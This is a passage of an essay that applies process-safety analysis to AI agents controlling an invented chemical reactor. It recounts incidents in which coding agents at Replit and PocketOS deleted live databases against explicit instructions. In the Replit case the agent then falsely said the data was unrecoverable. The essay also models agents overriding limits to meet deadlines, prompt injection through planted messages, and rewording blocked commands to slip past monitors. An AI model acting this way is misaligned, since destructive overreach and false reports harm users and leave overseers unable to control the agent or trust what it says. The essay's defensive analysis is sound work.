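With a trusting operator, the adviser does almost as much damage as an agent that controls the feed. The last row is stronger evidence against the claim, because it shows that if operators stop checking a new model that is so often right, the plant has 1.8 dangerous increases a year, up from 0.4, even though the model makes half as many mistakes and still has no permissions.

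Koelemij accepts that advice can influence action, but also describes the human as the final barrier between a recommendation and its consequence. An operator who follows nine out of ten bad recommendations is a weak barrier. It makes more sense to measure an adviser's authority by how often people act on its advice without checking it independently. The plant could estimate this by slipping bad recommendations into a training simulator.

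A similar incident occurred in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The agent then incorrectly reported that nobody could restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually.

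Removing the agent's authority over the database would have prevented the deletion, but not the bad advice about recovery. SaaStr says that this advice nearly made the data loss permanent, and that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on restoring data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. That is sensible, but it requires information that doesn't come through the agent, such as a list of backups or, at the reactor, a reading from a temperature gauge on the tank.

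### Inherently safer design

Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, argued in the 1970s that plants should avoid keeping dangerous material in the first place, because what isn't there can't leak. In this approach, called inherently safer design, engineers try to eliminate or shrink a hazard before they add alarms and shutdown systems. Koelemij criticises AI safety for having many protection layers but very few equivalents of inherent safety, since training and filters influence a model's behaviour without removing its abilities. This criticism mostly holds for people who build models, but people who deploy agents do have equivalents, including fewer permissions, reversible actions and smaller batches.

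A deletion at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, shows what happens without limited authority and independent protection. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes the incident. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a mismatch in login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and a single command deleted it in nine seconds.

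Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it worked for everything in the account. Crane wrote that Railway didn't offer narrower tokens. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that it did, but that its website didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token had far more authority than the job required. A narrower token might not have saved the database, because most of those Abdelwahab lists restrict which projects the holder can change, and a token for the live project could perhaps still have deleted its data. A token that could only change web addresses would have been safe.

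The deletion should also have been reversible. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older route that the agent used carried them out at once. Crane believed the recent backups were gone too and restored a three-month-old copy. Meanwhile, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Railway turned out to have other copies, and *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full. Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours.

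A delay like this helps only if somebody notices in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but if an agent deletes an archive that people open once a month, 48 hours won't be enough. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Others can be undone only for a limited time. For example, a decision to postpone a pump repair can be reversed only until the pump fails.

Smaller batches limit the damage from a mistake that nobody catches in time. Suppose an agent is wrong about which bookings have expired and starts deleting 10,000 of them. If software makes it stop after 100 until someone has looked at a sample, the company loses 100 bookings instead of 10,000.

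At the reactor, the batch is literally a batch. Suppose a full load of unreacted material would heat the tank by 150 °C if it all reacted at once without cooling, and the tank can withstand 120 °C. Starting from 60 °C, the tank can tolerate a rise of 60 °C. The rise is roughly proportional to the amount of material, so the largest safe amount is

$$\frac{120 - 60}{150} = 0.4$$

of a full load. The owners could install a feed vessel that holds only this much, and let an operator refill it after the previous portion has reacted. Then the agent couldn't overheat the tank with any combination of feed and cooling commands, provided that no other reaction starts below 120 °C. The price is three portions per batch instead of one continuous feed, which makes it harder to finish by Friday.

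### Layer of protection analysis

Some hazard will remain, and layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a quick way for the owners to find out whether their safeguards are enough. AIChE's *LOPA* describes it as a simplified method that uses order-of-magnitude estimates and examines one cause and one consequence at a time. The analyst multiplies the yearly frequency of the initiating event by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when needed.

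For the reactor, suppose the agent lets the feed outrun the cooling once in ten years. An operator who sees the temperature rise fails to stop the feed one time in ten, and the shutdown system fails one time in a hundred. The frequency of an explosion is then

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 \text{ a year}$$

or once in 10,000 years, which is exactly what the owners will accept.

The multiplication works only if each safeguard is an independent protection layer, one that works whatever caused the event and whatever other safeguards have failed. Suppose the agent also controls what the operator sees, by summarising the sensor readings and choosing which alarms to display. The misreading that led it to raise the feed could then also produce a reassuring summary. The operator can't respond to a problem that isn't on the screen, so this layer earns no credit:

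$$0.1 \times 1 \times 0.01 = 0.001 \text{ a year}$$

An explosion is now ten times as likely, although the tank, the operator and the shutdown system have not changed. A separate temperature gauge and alarm that bypass the agent would restore the credit at little cost.

*Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* (Beedle, 2020) applies the same rule to a vessel that can burst if it overfills. An alarm from the level controller gets no credit when that controller causes the overfilling, but it gets credit for reducing the risk tenfold when an operator's mistake is the cause. Analysts therefore have to check a safeguard's independence separately for each cause.

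Beedle also warns against being too strict. Two controllers in the same computer system rarely fail together if they use separate input/output cards, and a company that gives the second one no credit may spend a lot on equipment that barely reduces the risk. This argument is reasonable for conventional controllers but much weaker for the reactor's agent, because the same model, reading the same text, produces both the feed command and the summary on the screen.

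### What the numbers in LOPA leave out

William Bridges and Arthur Dowell helped to invent LOPA in the 1990s. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) complain that analysts pick values from a list without checking that they hold at the plant in question. One such value is the initiating frequency of 0.1 a year, which Beedle explains is the standard figure for an ordinary control loop, and usually a cautious one. Agents have no comparable track record, so for them the figure is only a placeholder, which the owners should compare with how often the tank actually gets too hot.

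Analysts also tend to define a safeguard too narrowly. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a pressure relief valve with an isolation valve next to it. Companies found that the relief valve itself failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time. But workers had accidentally left the isolation valve closed 1% to 4% of the time, even though it was tagged to stay open, and the relief valve can't work when the isolation valve is closed. Analysts therefore have to assume a 10% chance of failure for the pair until the site can prove a lower rate.

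For agents, a safeguard's boundary has to include everything that could disable the safeguard. If the shutdown system's tests are scheduled in the agent's calendar, the agent is inside that system's boundary, and the owners can't claim that the system fails only once in every hundred times it is needed. AIChE lists access security and management of change among the core attributes of a protection layer in LOPA, so a safeguard whose settings the agent can edit doesn't qualify.

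The owners might also want to count the agent as a safeguard, since it watches the temperature all day. According to slides from Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), the relevant international standard, IEC 61511, lets owners credit a plant's basic control system with reducing risk by less than a factor of ten, and that system includes the operators' actions. If the agent is part of basic control, the owners can't credit it with more than that, however capable it is. That limit seems about right until there is good data on how agents fail.

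### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when one cause disables several safeguards. Two monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous commands together miss only 1% if their misses are unrelated. Now suppose that 30% of each monitor's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a message that both misread. Then 3% of dangerous commands get past both monitors for the shared reason. Each monitor also misses 7% for its own reasons, and the two coincide in about 0.5% of cases:

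$$0.03 + 0.07 \times 0.07 \approx 0.035$$

Together the two monitors miss about 3.5%, three and a half times what independent monitors would miss. A third monitor with the same weakness lowers this only to about 3.0%, and adding more can't lower it below 3%. The money would be better spent on a different kind of check, such as a flow sensor.

Bridges and colleagues have seen companies hide shared parts. A safety system might have two sensors and two valves but a single controller that reads the sensors and closes the valves. Some companies model this as two separate systems, so their calculation ignores the shared controller and understates the risk. Bridges and colleagues say that if the layers aren't independent, analysts can't use LOPA and need a fault tree or an event tree.

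Their even blunter rule for people lets an analyst count any work team only once in a scenario, so a second operator on the same shift doesn't count as another layer. A similar rule would suit AI systems that check other AI systems. All monitors built on one model would count as a single layer, whatever their names or instructions. This is a little harsh, since a second check by the same model does catch some mistakes. But two copies of a model share their training, and an attacker who finds wording that gets past one copy can probably get past the other.

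### Thirteen models that vote

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, are much more optimistic about redundancy. Their system splits a task into small actions and has several models attempt each one. Software groups the answers by meaning and chooses the answer from the largest group. It starts with five answers and collects up to 13 if the vote is too close. The name comes from a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million, which the researchers say their system meets with models that are each wrong 5% of the time.

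If the errors were independent, the arithmetic would be right. At least seven of the 13 answers would have to be wrong for a wrong answer to win a majority, and this would happen about once in a million actions. But the researchers also measured how strongly the errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the models always fail together. For this case they give the formula

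$$P = (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{independent}} + \rho\,p$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation and $p$ is the error rate of one model. It assumes that the models sometimes all share the same fate and otherwise err separately. Putting the measured correlations into the formula gives very different results.

| Models that vote | Correlation | Error rate with 13 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary independent models | 0 | 0.0001% |
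| Different model families | 0.08 | 0.4% |
| One model with varied sampling | 0.18 | 0.9% |
| One model without that variation | 0.42 | 2.1% |

Even with different model families, the result is about 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the advertised 3.4. The formula is rough, and the true rate may be lower because two votes can share an error that the other 11 avoid. But the 13 votes came from only three models, so many must have come from the same one, which could make the rate higher.

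Patel and colleagues also state, because of an algebra mistake, that the scheme can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. Their formula gives an error rate of about 5% at that correlation, no better than a single model. The highest correlation that would meet the standard is about 0.00005.

Voting is still useful against random errors. By the same formula, using different model families cuts the error rate from 5% to 0.4%, and it works much better than asking one model 13 times. But Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that all the models share, and that it failed in their tests when the task was ambiguous or needed specialist knowledge. The message "Seal replaced" is ambiguous because it doesn't name the pump. Patel and colleagues also assume that nobody is trying to cause errors, but a planted message would reach all 13 models.

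### Thousands of demands a day

Engineers designed LOPA for safeguards that rarely have to act, perhaps once in several years. An agent can trigger a safeguard far more often. Suppose an office agent attempts 2,000 actions a day and one in 10,000 would break a limit. That is 73 harmful attempts a year. If the software that checks its actions misses one in a hundred of these, a harmful action gets through about once every 16 months on average.

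How much the frequency matters depends on how the safeguard fails. Suppose the reactor's shutdown system develops a hidden fault once in 50 years and a technician tests it every year. A fault then goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the system is out of action about 1% of the time, which is one way to arrive at a failure rate of one in a hundred.

If the tank overheats once in ten years, the analyst can multiply as usual. If it overheats every week, multiplying overestimates the risk, predicting an explosion every two years. The safeguard works every week until it develops a fault, and the tank explodes a few days later, so there is an explosion about once in 50 years. The earlier target of one failure in 500,000 demands is therefore too strict for this kind of safeguard, but the explosion rate is still 200 times the owners' goal of one in 10,000 years.

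An AI monitor may catch a command once and miss the same command later. Each demand on the monitor is therefore a new chance to fail, and the expected number of failures is the number of demands multiplied by the probability of failure per demand. If the monitor blocks a command, the agent may also reword it and try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts gets through is about 63%.

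One advantage of frequent use is that it reveals faults. Beedle describes a pressure controller that operators also use every six weeks to vent a vessel. If it has broken, they find out during routine venting, which lowers the chance that it fails in an emergency from about 10% to about 1%. The reactor's owners could get the same benefit by testing the shutdown system more often.

### Barriers that a better model can get through

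A software barrier, such as a permission check or an isolated test environment, holds only as long as the agent can't find a way past it. A pump doesn't learn to get around a relief valve, but AI models are getting better at getting past software barriers. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two newer OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The two newer models had their safeguards off and extra initial access because of a setup error.

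A software barrier's failure rate applies only to the models it was tested against. The owners should treat a new model as a change to every software safeguard around it, and withdraw those safeguards' risk-reduction credit until they have repeated the tests. The shutdown system's credit lasts longer if its sensor and valve have their own wiring and no connection to the agent's network, though a clever agent could still use its advice to persuade a technician to bypass them.

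### Enforcing limits outside the model

Lemkin's eleven warnings and the rules against destructive commands that Crane says PocketOS had given its agent were all instructions to a model, and none of them worked. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advisory and that the systems that carry out the agent's commands must enforce the rules. Koelemij would let AI optimise a plant but not protect it, and would bar it from changing shutdown logic, trip settings or alarms that serve as safeguards. The rules for the calendar agent follow the same principle.

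The main advantage of the limit is that it works regardless of why a command was issued. It also protects against mistakes by people. In 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted data from the live database server while trying to clear a spare one.

The limit has to be at a point that every command passes through. Abdelwahab writes that an agent can't go rogue through Railway's own connector for AI tools, because the connector offers only a fixed set of tools. But the PocketOS agent found a token and sent its command by another route, so the connector's limits didn't apply. For the reactor, the best place to limit the feed is at the feed pump.

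These limits make agents less useful. Replit now prevents its agent from modifying the live database at all. The agent can usually read a copy, which may be slightly out of date, but the owner has to edit live data by hand. If 300 customer records contain the same typing error, the agent can find them all but can't correct them in the live database. This restriction seems reasonable for a database that a business depends on, but perhaps too strict for a hobby project. Replit doesn't say how much time its customers lose.

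Asking a person to approve each action is safer in theory but quickly becomes impractical. If one approval takes 30 seconds, approving 2,000 actions a day would take more than 16 hours. Crane wants confirmation only for destructive operations, in a form that the agent can't complete alone, such as a code sent to someone's phone. That would have been enough at PocketOS, where the agent needed only one destructive operation to cause the damage.

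The reactor's owners can also keep some of the agent's usefulness by restricting only its increases to the feed. The agent could lower the feed at any time, because less feed means less material to react, but software outside the agent would check every increase against the measured cooling flow. The agent could then still respond within seconds if the pump slowed. The cooling command needs a limit in both directions, because too much cooling lets unreacted material build up.

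## Combining AI safety, process safety and cyber security

A feed limit enforced at the pump stops a dangerous increase whether the agent misread a message, obeyed one planted by an attacker or put Friday's deadline first. But the limit depends on a measurement of the cooling flow, and an attacker who can alter that measurement can bypass the limit. A team that considered only mistakes would probably have stopped checking before it found this weakness.

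The argument for combining the three disciplines has three premises:

- Harm can begin with an accident, an attack, or an agent that oversteps its task without being told to.
- These causes can lead to the same harm, which may be physical, like an explosion, or digital, like a deleted database.
- A safeguard that works against one cause can fail against another.

If all three premises are true, somebody has to check every safeguard against every kind of cause. Suppose the process safety team trusts the shutdown system because it rarely breaks, and the security team ignores it because it isn't part of the office network. Then nobody has checked whether an intruder could switch it off. The premises don't show that the disciplines should merge, though, because a shared list of safeguards might be enough.

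### Koelemij's shared path

Koelemij draws the convergence of causes as a path that runs from model behaviour through digital disturbance, compromised objectives, loss of control integrity, process deviation and hazardous condition to physical consequence. Beside the path, Koelemij lists AI safety, cyber security, process safety and control automation as different places where trouble can enter.

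If someone changes the reactor agent's target from three batches to four, the agent works as designed and speeds up the feed. The temperature then rises above its intended range, the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, and the tank bursts. A flow sensor stuck at a high value is a different initial cause, but it leads to the same sequence from the temperature rise onwards.

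The least familiar stage, "control integrity", is Koelemij's term for a system's ability to keep the process within its intended boundaries even when data, timing or the model's behaviour is unreliable. It is broader than data integrity. For example, a flow reading from 20 minutes ago can be authentic, and so pass a security check, but be too old to justify raising the feed.

Koelemij wants each discipline to keep its own methods, assumptions and responsibilities. The organisation would join them around the path, with shared risk criteria and someone with the authority to settle conflicts. Leveson (2020) goes further, proposing a single definition that covers both safety and security, and new integrated methods of analysis. Both positions have merit. Separate methods make sense for finding causes, because people who understand runaway reactions rarely know much about stolen logins. But people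 near the tank want to prevent an explosion however it starts, so there is little reason to keep two lists of losses.

The path gives an analyst no method for finding causes or testing safeguards. Some cases also skip stages; an honest misreading, for example, involves no compromised objective. The path ends in physical harm, so an analyst would have to replace the last few stages to describe an incident like the PocketOS deletion.

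### Three ways to join safety and security analysis

Engineers were combining safety and security analysis before language models controlled equipment. Three of their methods start from different points.

| Method | Starting point | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| STPA-Sec | Losses and the control structure | How could a dangerous command come about, by accident or on purpose? |
| Security review of a process hazard analysis | A finished hazard analysis, such as a HAZOP | Could someone who controls the computers cause this scenario and disable every safeguard? |
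| Consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering | The few worst events | If a skilled attacker is already inside, how can engineers make the event impossible? |

**STPA-Sec.** *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) shifted the focus of security analysis from threats to the system structure that lets a threat do damage. STPA-Sec has the same stages as STPA, but analysts also consider deliberate causes of unsafe commands.

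The Stuxnet malware damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. An STPA team could have written the scenario "the centrifuge runs at a damaging speed while the operators see old readings" without thinking of sabotage. STPA-Sec requires the team to add that someone might cause it deliberately.

The approach saves effort because a plant has few kinds of loss to prevent but very many possible attackers. It offers little help with working out what an attacker would do, which depends on the attacker's skills, access and aims. A team would still want an attack tree or a catalogue like ATLAS for that stage.

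An agent learns about the plant largely through text, so an attacker can mislead it by writing a message, without touching a sensor. The team also needs to consider cases where the agent puts its goal ahead of a limit even when nothing is broken and nobody is attacking.

A security PHA review starts from a finished process hazard analysis (PHA). For each scenario, the reviewer asks whether an attacker who had taken over the control computers could produce its cause. If so, the reviewer asks whether the attacker could also disable each safeguard. One safeguard out of the attacker's reach, such as a spring-loaded relief valve, is enough to move on to the next scenario. The International Society of Automation published the method in an article (ISA, 2016), and Marszal and McGlone (2019) turned it into a book, *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity*.

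If the attacker can defeat everything and the consequences are serious, the team can either add a safeguard that no computer controls or set a "security level" from 1 to 4, which determines how strictly the plant must protect its control system.

Marszal's *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants* describes a runaway reaction similar to the one at the invented plant. A reactor contains several beds of catalyst, and cold hydrogen enters between them to carry heat away. If the hydrogen valve closes, the next bed heats up, the reaction accelerates and the metal eventually fails. The plant has two alarms that rely on an operator to respond and one automatic shutdown. An attacker in the control system could close the valve and disable all three safeguards at once by freezing the operators' display at its last good value and holding the shutdown's output in its normal position.

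If the likely result is a fire that kills one person, Marszal's example criteria require level 2. If it is a toxic cloud that kills several people outside the plant, they require level 4, which most plants could reach only with difficult and expensive changes. A relief valve can't stop this reaction, and a stronger vessel doesn't help because the temperature has no upper limit. Marszal's solution is to add an analog copy of the shutdown, with no software to hack. A second temperature sensor sends a current to a simple relay, which cuts the power to the shutdown valve when the current passes a set value.

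Dale Peterson (2019), a specialist in industrial security, likes the book's examples but worries about its security levels. A scenario that could kill one person and cost up to \$50 million might need only level 2, which allows remote access from an untrusted network with a username and password. His complaint seems fair, since the dismissed contractor at the reactor needs only a username and password. Marszal and McGlone do, however, tell readers to look for an unhackable safeguard first.

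An agent can also act through people to affect equipment that the method treats as unhackable. Marszal and McGlone count a hand-cranked bypass valve as unhackable because no computer can move it, but an agent that writes technicians' work orders can tell a technician to crank it. A relief valve contains no software either, but somebody has to inspect it, and the agent may schedule the inspection. The reviewer should therefore also ask what a person would do on the agent's advice.

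It is also a little too lenient to stop reviewing a scenario after finding one unhackable safeguard. For example, a relief valve doesn't work while the isolation valve beside it is closed, and an attacker who can read the maintenance messages can wait until someone leaves it closed. And since the review starts from an existing analysis, it has the same gaps. If the HAZOP team never considered a postponed repair together with a faster feed and lower cooling, the reviewer has no such scenario to check.

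The US government's Idaho National Laboratory developed **consequence-driven engineering** for critical infrastructure such as power grids. The method starts by assuming that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network. Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, assume that this attacker has every credential, physical access, the right equipment and a good understanding of the process.

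The work has four phases. The team first picks the events with the worst impact, without estimating how likely an attack is. It can score each event 0, 1, 3 or 5 on criteria such as the length of an outage, the danger to people, the cost, and whether anyone could trust the system again. Second, it maps the systems involved and looks for "unverified trust". Third, it works out what an attacker would need to know. Finally, it tries to make the physical effect impossible through engineering, and relies on detecting the attacker only where that fails.

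These assumptions also suit a team that treats the reactor's agent as an untrusted insider, since the agent already has access, credentials and detailed knowledge of the process.

The method also highlights equipment that is identical across sites. Freeman and colleagues describe a utility that buys one type of control device for all its sites, so a single piece of malware could disable them all. A company that runs the same model at 40 reactors has the same problem. One planted message might work at every site, and one faulty update from the developer could change the behaviour of all 40 agents at once.

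Freeman and colleagues call the process "a considerable undertaking". Dale Peterson's *Consequence and INL's CCE* (2021) recommends it mainly to organisations new to industrial security. It also offers a two-sentence alternative that begins with identifying the high-consequence events a cyber attack could cause. For a plant with one small reactor, this alternative is probably more sensible.

### How separate the fields still are

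*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 262 papers on checking the behaviour of agents and other autonomous systems. Safety was the main subject of 61. Of these, 23 dealt with functional safety, which covers errors and failures, 29 dealt with attacks, and only 9 (about 15%) dealt with both.

The researchers put both kinds of paper under "safety" because the problems interact. An injected instruction can cause a physical hazard, and an emergency stop has to work during an attack. But they warn that addressing one kind of problem doesn't address the other, because the threats, standards and methods differ. Their counts of methods suggest where the gap is widest. A paper can appear in more than one row.

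| Kind of evidence | Functional safety (23 papers) | Attacks (29 papers) | Both (9 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 13 | 21 | 4 |
| Monitors that watch a running agent | 12 | 13 | 7 |
| Tests with a real or simulated physical process | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Structured safety arguments | 3 | 0 | 0 |

None of the papers that dealt only with attacks tested those attacks on a physical process, real or simulated. The reactor's owners would most want evidence from such tests. The joint papers are mostly about monitors, which makes sense because a monitor can block a dangerous command without identifying its source.

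These counts don't measure the quality of the papers. One reviewer chose them all from work that appeared by March 2026, and every safety paper with a physical process came from a single database. A different search might find a few more, but it seems unlikely to turn 9 into a majority.

The survey also includes an invented example of an agent that helps set up industrial motors. The agent's tool returns machine settings saved before a software update, the agent recommends a higher current limit and a restart, and a second restart order goes out through another channel. Mirto and colleagues use the example to show that checking any single aspect would catch one defect but miss the full sequence of events. The defects in the example are all accidental, but someone who could make the tool return old settings could produce the same dangerous recommendation on purpose. A combined analysis would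 include that possibility.

### NVIDIA and Lakera's framework

Researchers from the chip company NVIDIA and the security company Lakera tried to combine safety and security in a working product. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) defines safety as preventing unacceptable outcomes, whether accidental or adversarial, and security as protection against attackers. In this framework, a security failure matters because of the harm it leads to, such as the unsafe decisions an agent makes after its memory is poisoned.

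In the framework, one AI agent attacks the system under test, another defends it and a third scores the results. A fourth would oversee the whole workflow, which the researchers leave for future work. They tested the approach on NVIDIA's research assistant, which searches documents and the web, then writes a report.

To test planted text, the researchers inserted it directly into the search results, instead of trying to get a poisoned document past the search tool, and watched what each later stage did with it. This shows which stage resists an attack, and it can reveal weaknesses in later stages that would go untested if the search tool didn't retrieve the document. However, the scores overstate how often a real attacker would succeed, because a real attacker has to get the document retrieved first.

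They wrote 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each and ran every attack five times:

$$22 \times 21 \times 5 = 2{,}310 \text{ runs}$$

Scoring each run at three stages produced 6,930 measurements between 0 and 1, where 1 means the attack fully succeeded. For text planted in search results, the average score fell from 0.38 at the first stage to 0.17 in the final report. For harmful requests typed in by the user, it rose from 0.42 to 0.44.

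Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assistant's several stages give some protection against bad outside data but almost none against bad users. That may be right, but the two groups of attacks also had different aims. Many of the planted texts tried to add an irrelevant link or phrase that later editing might remove anyway, while several of the users' requests made the harmful subject the topic of the whole report. We should not expect later stages to weaken an attack in the same way at the reactor, where the agent may raise the feed at the first stage.

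A second experiment tested 2,200 harmful requests with and without two defences: extra rules in the prompts and a small model that screens text. The defences cut the success rate from 24.0% to 3.7%, or from about 528 successes to about 81. That is a big improvement for a research assistant, but it would be far from sufficient for a controller where one success can be fatal.

The scores are rough. In the first experiment, the language model that did much of the scoring agreed exactly with people on 76.8% of a sample of 99 outputs, although most of the disagreements were small. The researchers also didn't measure how much useful work the defences blocked in that experiment.

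The framework only partly combines the fields. It measures attacks by the harm they do to people, which is an advance on counting software weaknesses. But the tests cover deliberate misuse and leave out accidental failures, such as those from ambiguous goals. The assistant had read-only tools and followed its steps in a fixed order, so the tests couldn't show an attack leading to a dangerous action. Ghosh and colleagues also say they will use "safety" and "security" interchangeably, although they explain that an honest error falls under only one of them.

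### One analysis of the reactor for all three causes

A combined analysis of the reactor can start from the explosion and the two hazards that can cause it, more heat than the cooling can remove and too much unreacted material. The analysts then list the agent's unsafe commands and look for three causes of each. Here, "uninstructed" describes only an agent that understands its limits and oversteps them, a narrower definition than the agencies'.

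| Unsafe command | Accidental cause | Hostile cause | Uninstructed cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the feed while the pump is worn | "Seal replaced" was about another pump | The contractor posts "seal replaced" as a lie | The batch would otherwise miss Friday's deadline |
| Doesn't cut the feed when the cooling flow drops | The flow sensor sticks | An intruder freezes the flow reading | A cut would spoil the batch |
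| Postpones the pump repair before a faster batch | The technician judged the pump at a slower feed | The contractor writes that the new seal hasn't arrived | The repair would cost two hours of production |
| Overcools the tank with the feed still running | The temperature sensor reads too high | An intruder raises the temperature reading | A wide margin avoids an emergency stop, so the agent ignores its minimum temperature |

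Accidental and hostile causes often look identical from inside the plant. The words "seal replaced" are the same whether the cause is an accident or an attack, and a reading frozen by an attacker looks like a stuck sensor. A safeguard that has to distinguish accidents from attacks before it acts will therefore sometimes fail.

Next, the analysts check each safeguard against all three causes.

| Safeguard | Accidental | Hostile | Uninstructed |
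|---|---|---|---|
| A standing rule in the agent's instructions | Fails if the agent thinks it has met the rule | Fails if a message persuades the agent that the rule is met or cancelled | Fails if the agent puts the goal first |
| A second agent on the same model that approves increases | May misread the same message | May believe the same lie | May give the deadline the same priority |
| Software that checks the cooling flow before an increase | Works if the sensor is right | Fails if an intruder controls the reading or the software | Works if the agent has no way around it |
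| The automatic shutdown | Works unless it has a hidden fault | Fails if an intruder can reach its controller | Works if the agent can't reach it or delay its tests |
| A feed vessel that holds 0.4 of a full load | Works unless someone refills it too early | Works unless someone tricks the operator into refilling it early | Works unless the agent persuades the operator to refill it early |

Some invented numbers show how much the answers can differ. Suppose the shutdown runs on a programmable controller connected to the plant's network, and an intruder on that network can disable both the flow check and the shutdown.

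| Cause of a dangerous feed increase | Attempts a year | Flow check fails | Shutdown fails | Explosions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 0.0001 |
| Hostile | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.01 |
| Uninstructed | 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.001 |

A team that considered only accidents would report one explosion in 10,000 years, which meets the owners' target. The three rows together give 0.0111 explosions a year, or one in about 90 years. Although the attack is the rarest of the three causes, it accounts for nine tenths of the risk because it makes both safeguards fail at once. The rate of one attack a century is a guess, but the two entries of 100% don't depend on it.

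The owners could now add a relay like Marszal's. Suppose it closes the same feed valve as the shutdown. A stuck valve would then defeat both, so a cautious analyst gives the relay no credit in the other two rows. In the hostile row, the relay and valve together fail 1% of the time, which brings that row down to 0.0001. The new total is

$$0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0012$$

or one explosion in about 830 years. Most of the remaining risk comes from the agent overstepping its limits, and more network security won't reduce it. The owners would need to take away some of the agent's authority. The relay's tests, like the shutdown system's, should stay out of the agent's calendar.

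The relay doesn't help with the overcooled tank. It acts when the temperature is high, and by then the unreacted material is already there. The small feed vessel does help, because 0.4 of a load can't overheat the tank even if it all reacts at once. But suppose the operator refills the vessel before the first portion has reacted, and the tank then receives the second portion too. It now holds 0.8 of a load. A full load would heat the tank by 150 °C, so even from a cold start at 30 °C the temperature could reach

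$$30 + 0.8 \times 150 = 150\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

which is well above the 120 °C that the tank can withstand. So the whole safeguard comes down to how the operator knows that the first portion has reacted. The agent's word isn't good enough for any of the three causes. A low heat output isn't either, because a cold tank gives off little heat whether the reaction has finished or has barely started. The operator needs a chemical sample from the tank.

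Specialists in any one discipline would probably not have written that requirement. It takes chemistry to see why the low heat is misleading, and security and AI safety to see why the operator can't rely on the agent's summary.

### Attackers who want the plant to stop

Safety engineers usually design a system to stop when something looks wrong, so an attacker can easily halt the plant by making something look wrong. If any suspicious message triggered the reactor's shutdown, the contractor could stop production all week by posting one such message a day.

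Marszal and McGlone accept this tradeoff. In a plant that passes their review, a well-trained attacker with full access to an operator's station could still shut down the process but couldn't physically damage it. Putting damage prevention ahead of keeping the process running is clearly right for the reactor, because a spoiled batch is much better than an explosion. It is less clearly right for a power grid, where an outage may itself endanger people, and many of the events that Freeman and colleagues want to prevent are outages.

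The conflict exists whether or not anyone combines the analyses, but separate teams are less likely to notice it before a security alarm stops the process. In a combined analysis, the owners can list a long stoppage as a separate loss and match the response to the evidence. For example, a doubtful message could block increases in the feed but leave the plant running. A low cooling flow would cut the feed, and a high temperature would trigger the full shutdown. Someone who logged in and sent false messages could then slow production, but would need access to the sensors to stop it.

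"Stop" needs a precise meaning. Stopping the feed is safe, but stopping the cooling pump as well could cause an explosion. Mirto and colleagues note that researchers working on agents rarely specify a safe stop that still works when the goal is vague or someone is interfering. They also do not assume that defences against prompt injection will work well with gradual shutdown procedures, so someone would have to test the two together.

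### Sharing hazards without helping attackers

Process safety depends on telling people about hazards, because operators, firefighters and neighbours can't prepare for a danger nobody has told them about. But security specialists prefer to keep weaknesses secret, and the combined tables above would be useful to an attacker. Marszal and McGlone make this point about ordinary hazard analyses, which interest both attackers and defenders because they describe exactly how an accident happens.

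Governments have faced the same problem. After Bhopal, the US Congress passed a law in 1986 that made plants tell communities about their dangerous chemicals. In 1999, Congress restricted access to the worst-case accident scenarios that plants file, because officials feared that terrorists would use them. The public can still read them in federal reading rooms.

The reactor's owners could divide the analysis in a similar way. Everyone on the site should know the hazards, the safeguards and what to do in an emergency. The owners can share the hostile causes and any unfixed weaknesses with only the few people who need them. They should also keep this restricted part out of any folder that the agent can search, because it describes how to get around the agent's limits.

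Secrecy matters less if the safeguards are physical. Knowing the temperature at which a relay cuts the power doesn't help someone who can't reach the relay. Secrecy also wouldn't have kept much from the dismissed contractor, who worked at the plant. If publishing a safeguard's design would defeat it, the owners should probably replace it.

### Keeping a joint analysis up to date

The reactor's analysis has four unsafe commands, three causes and five safeguards, which makes 60 combinations to check. A larger plant with 200 unsafe commands, three causes and ten safeguards would have 6,000. Nobody will check that many carefully, and a team that tries may copy answers from one row to the next.

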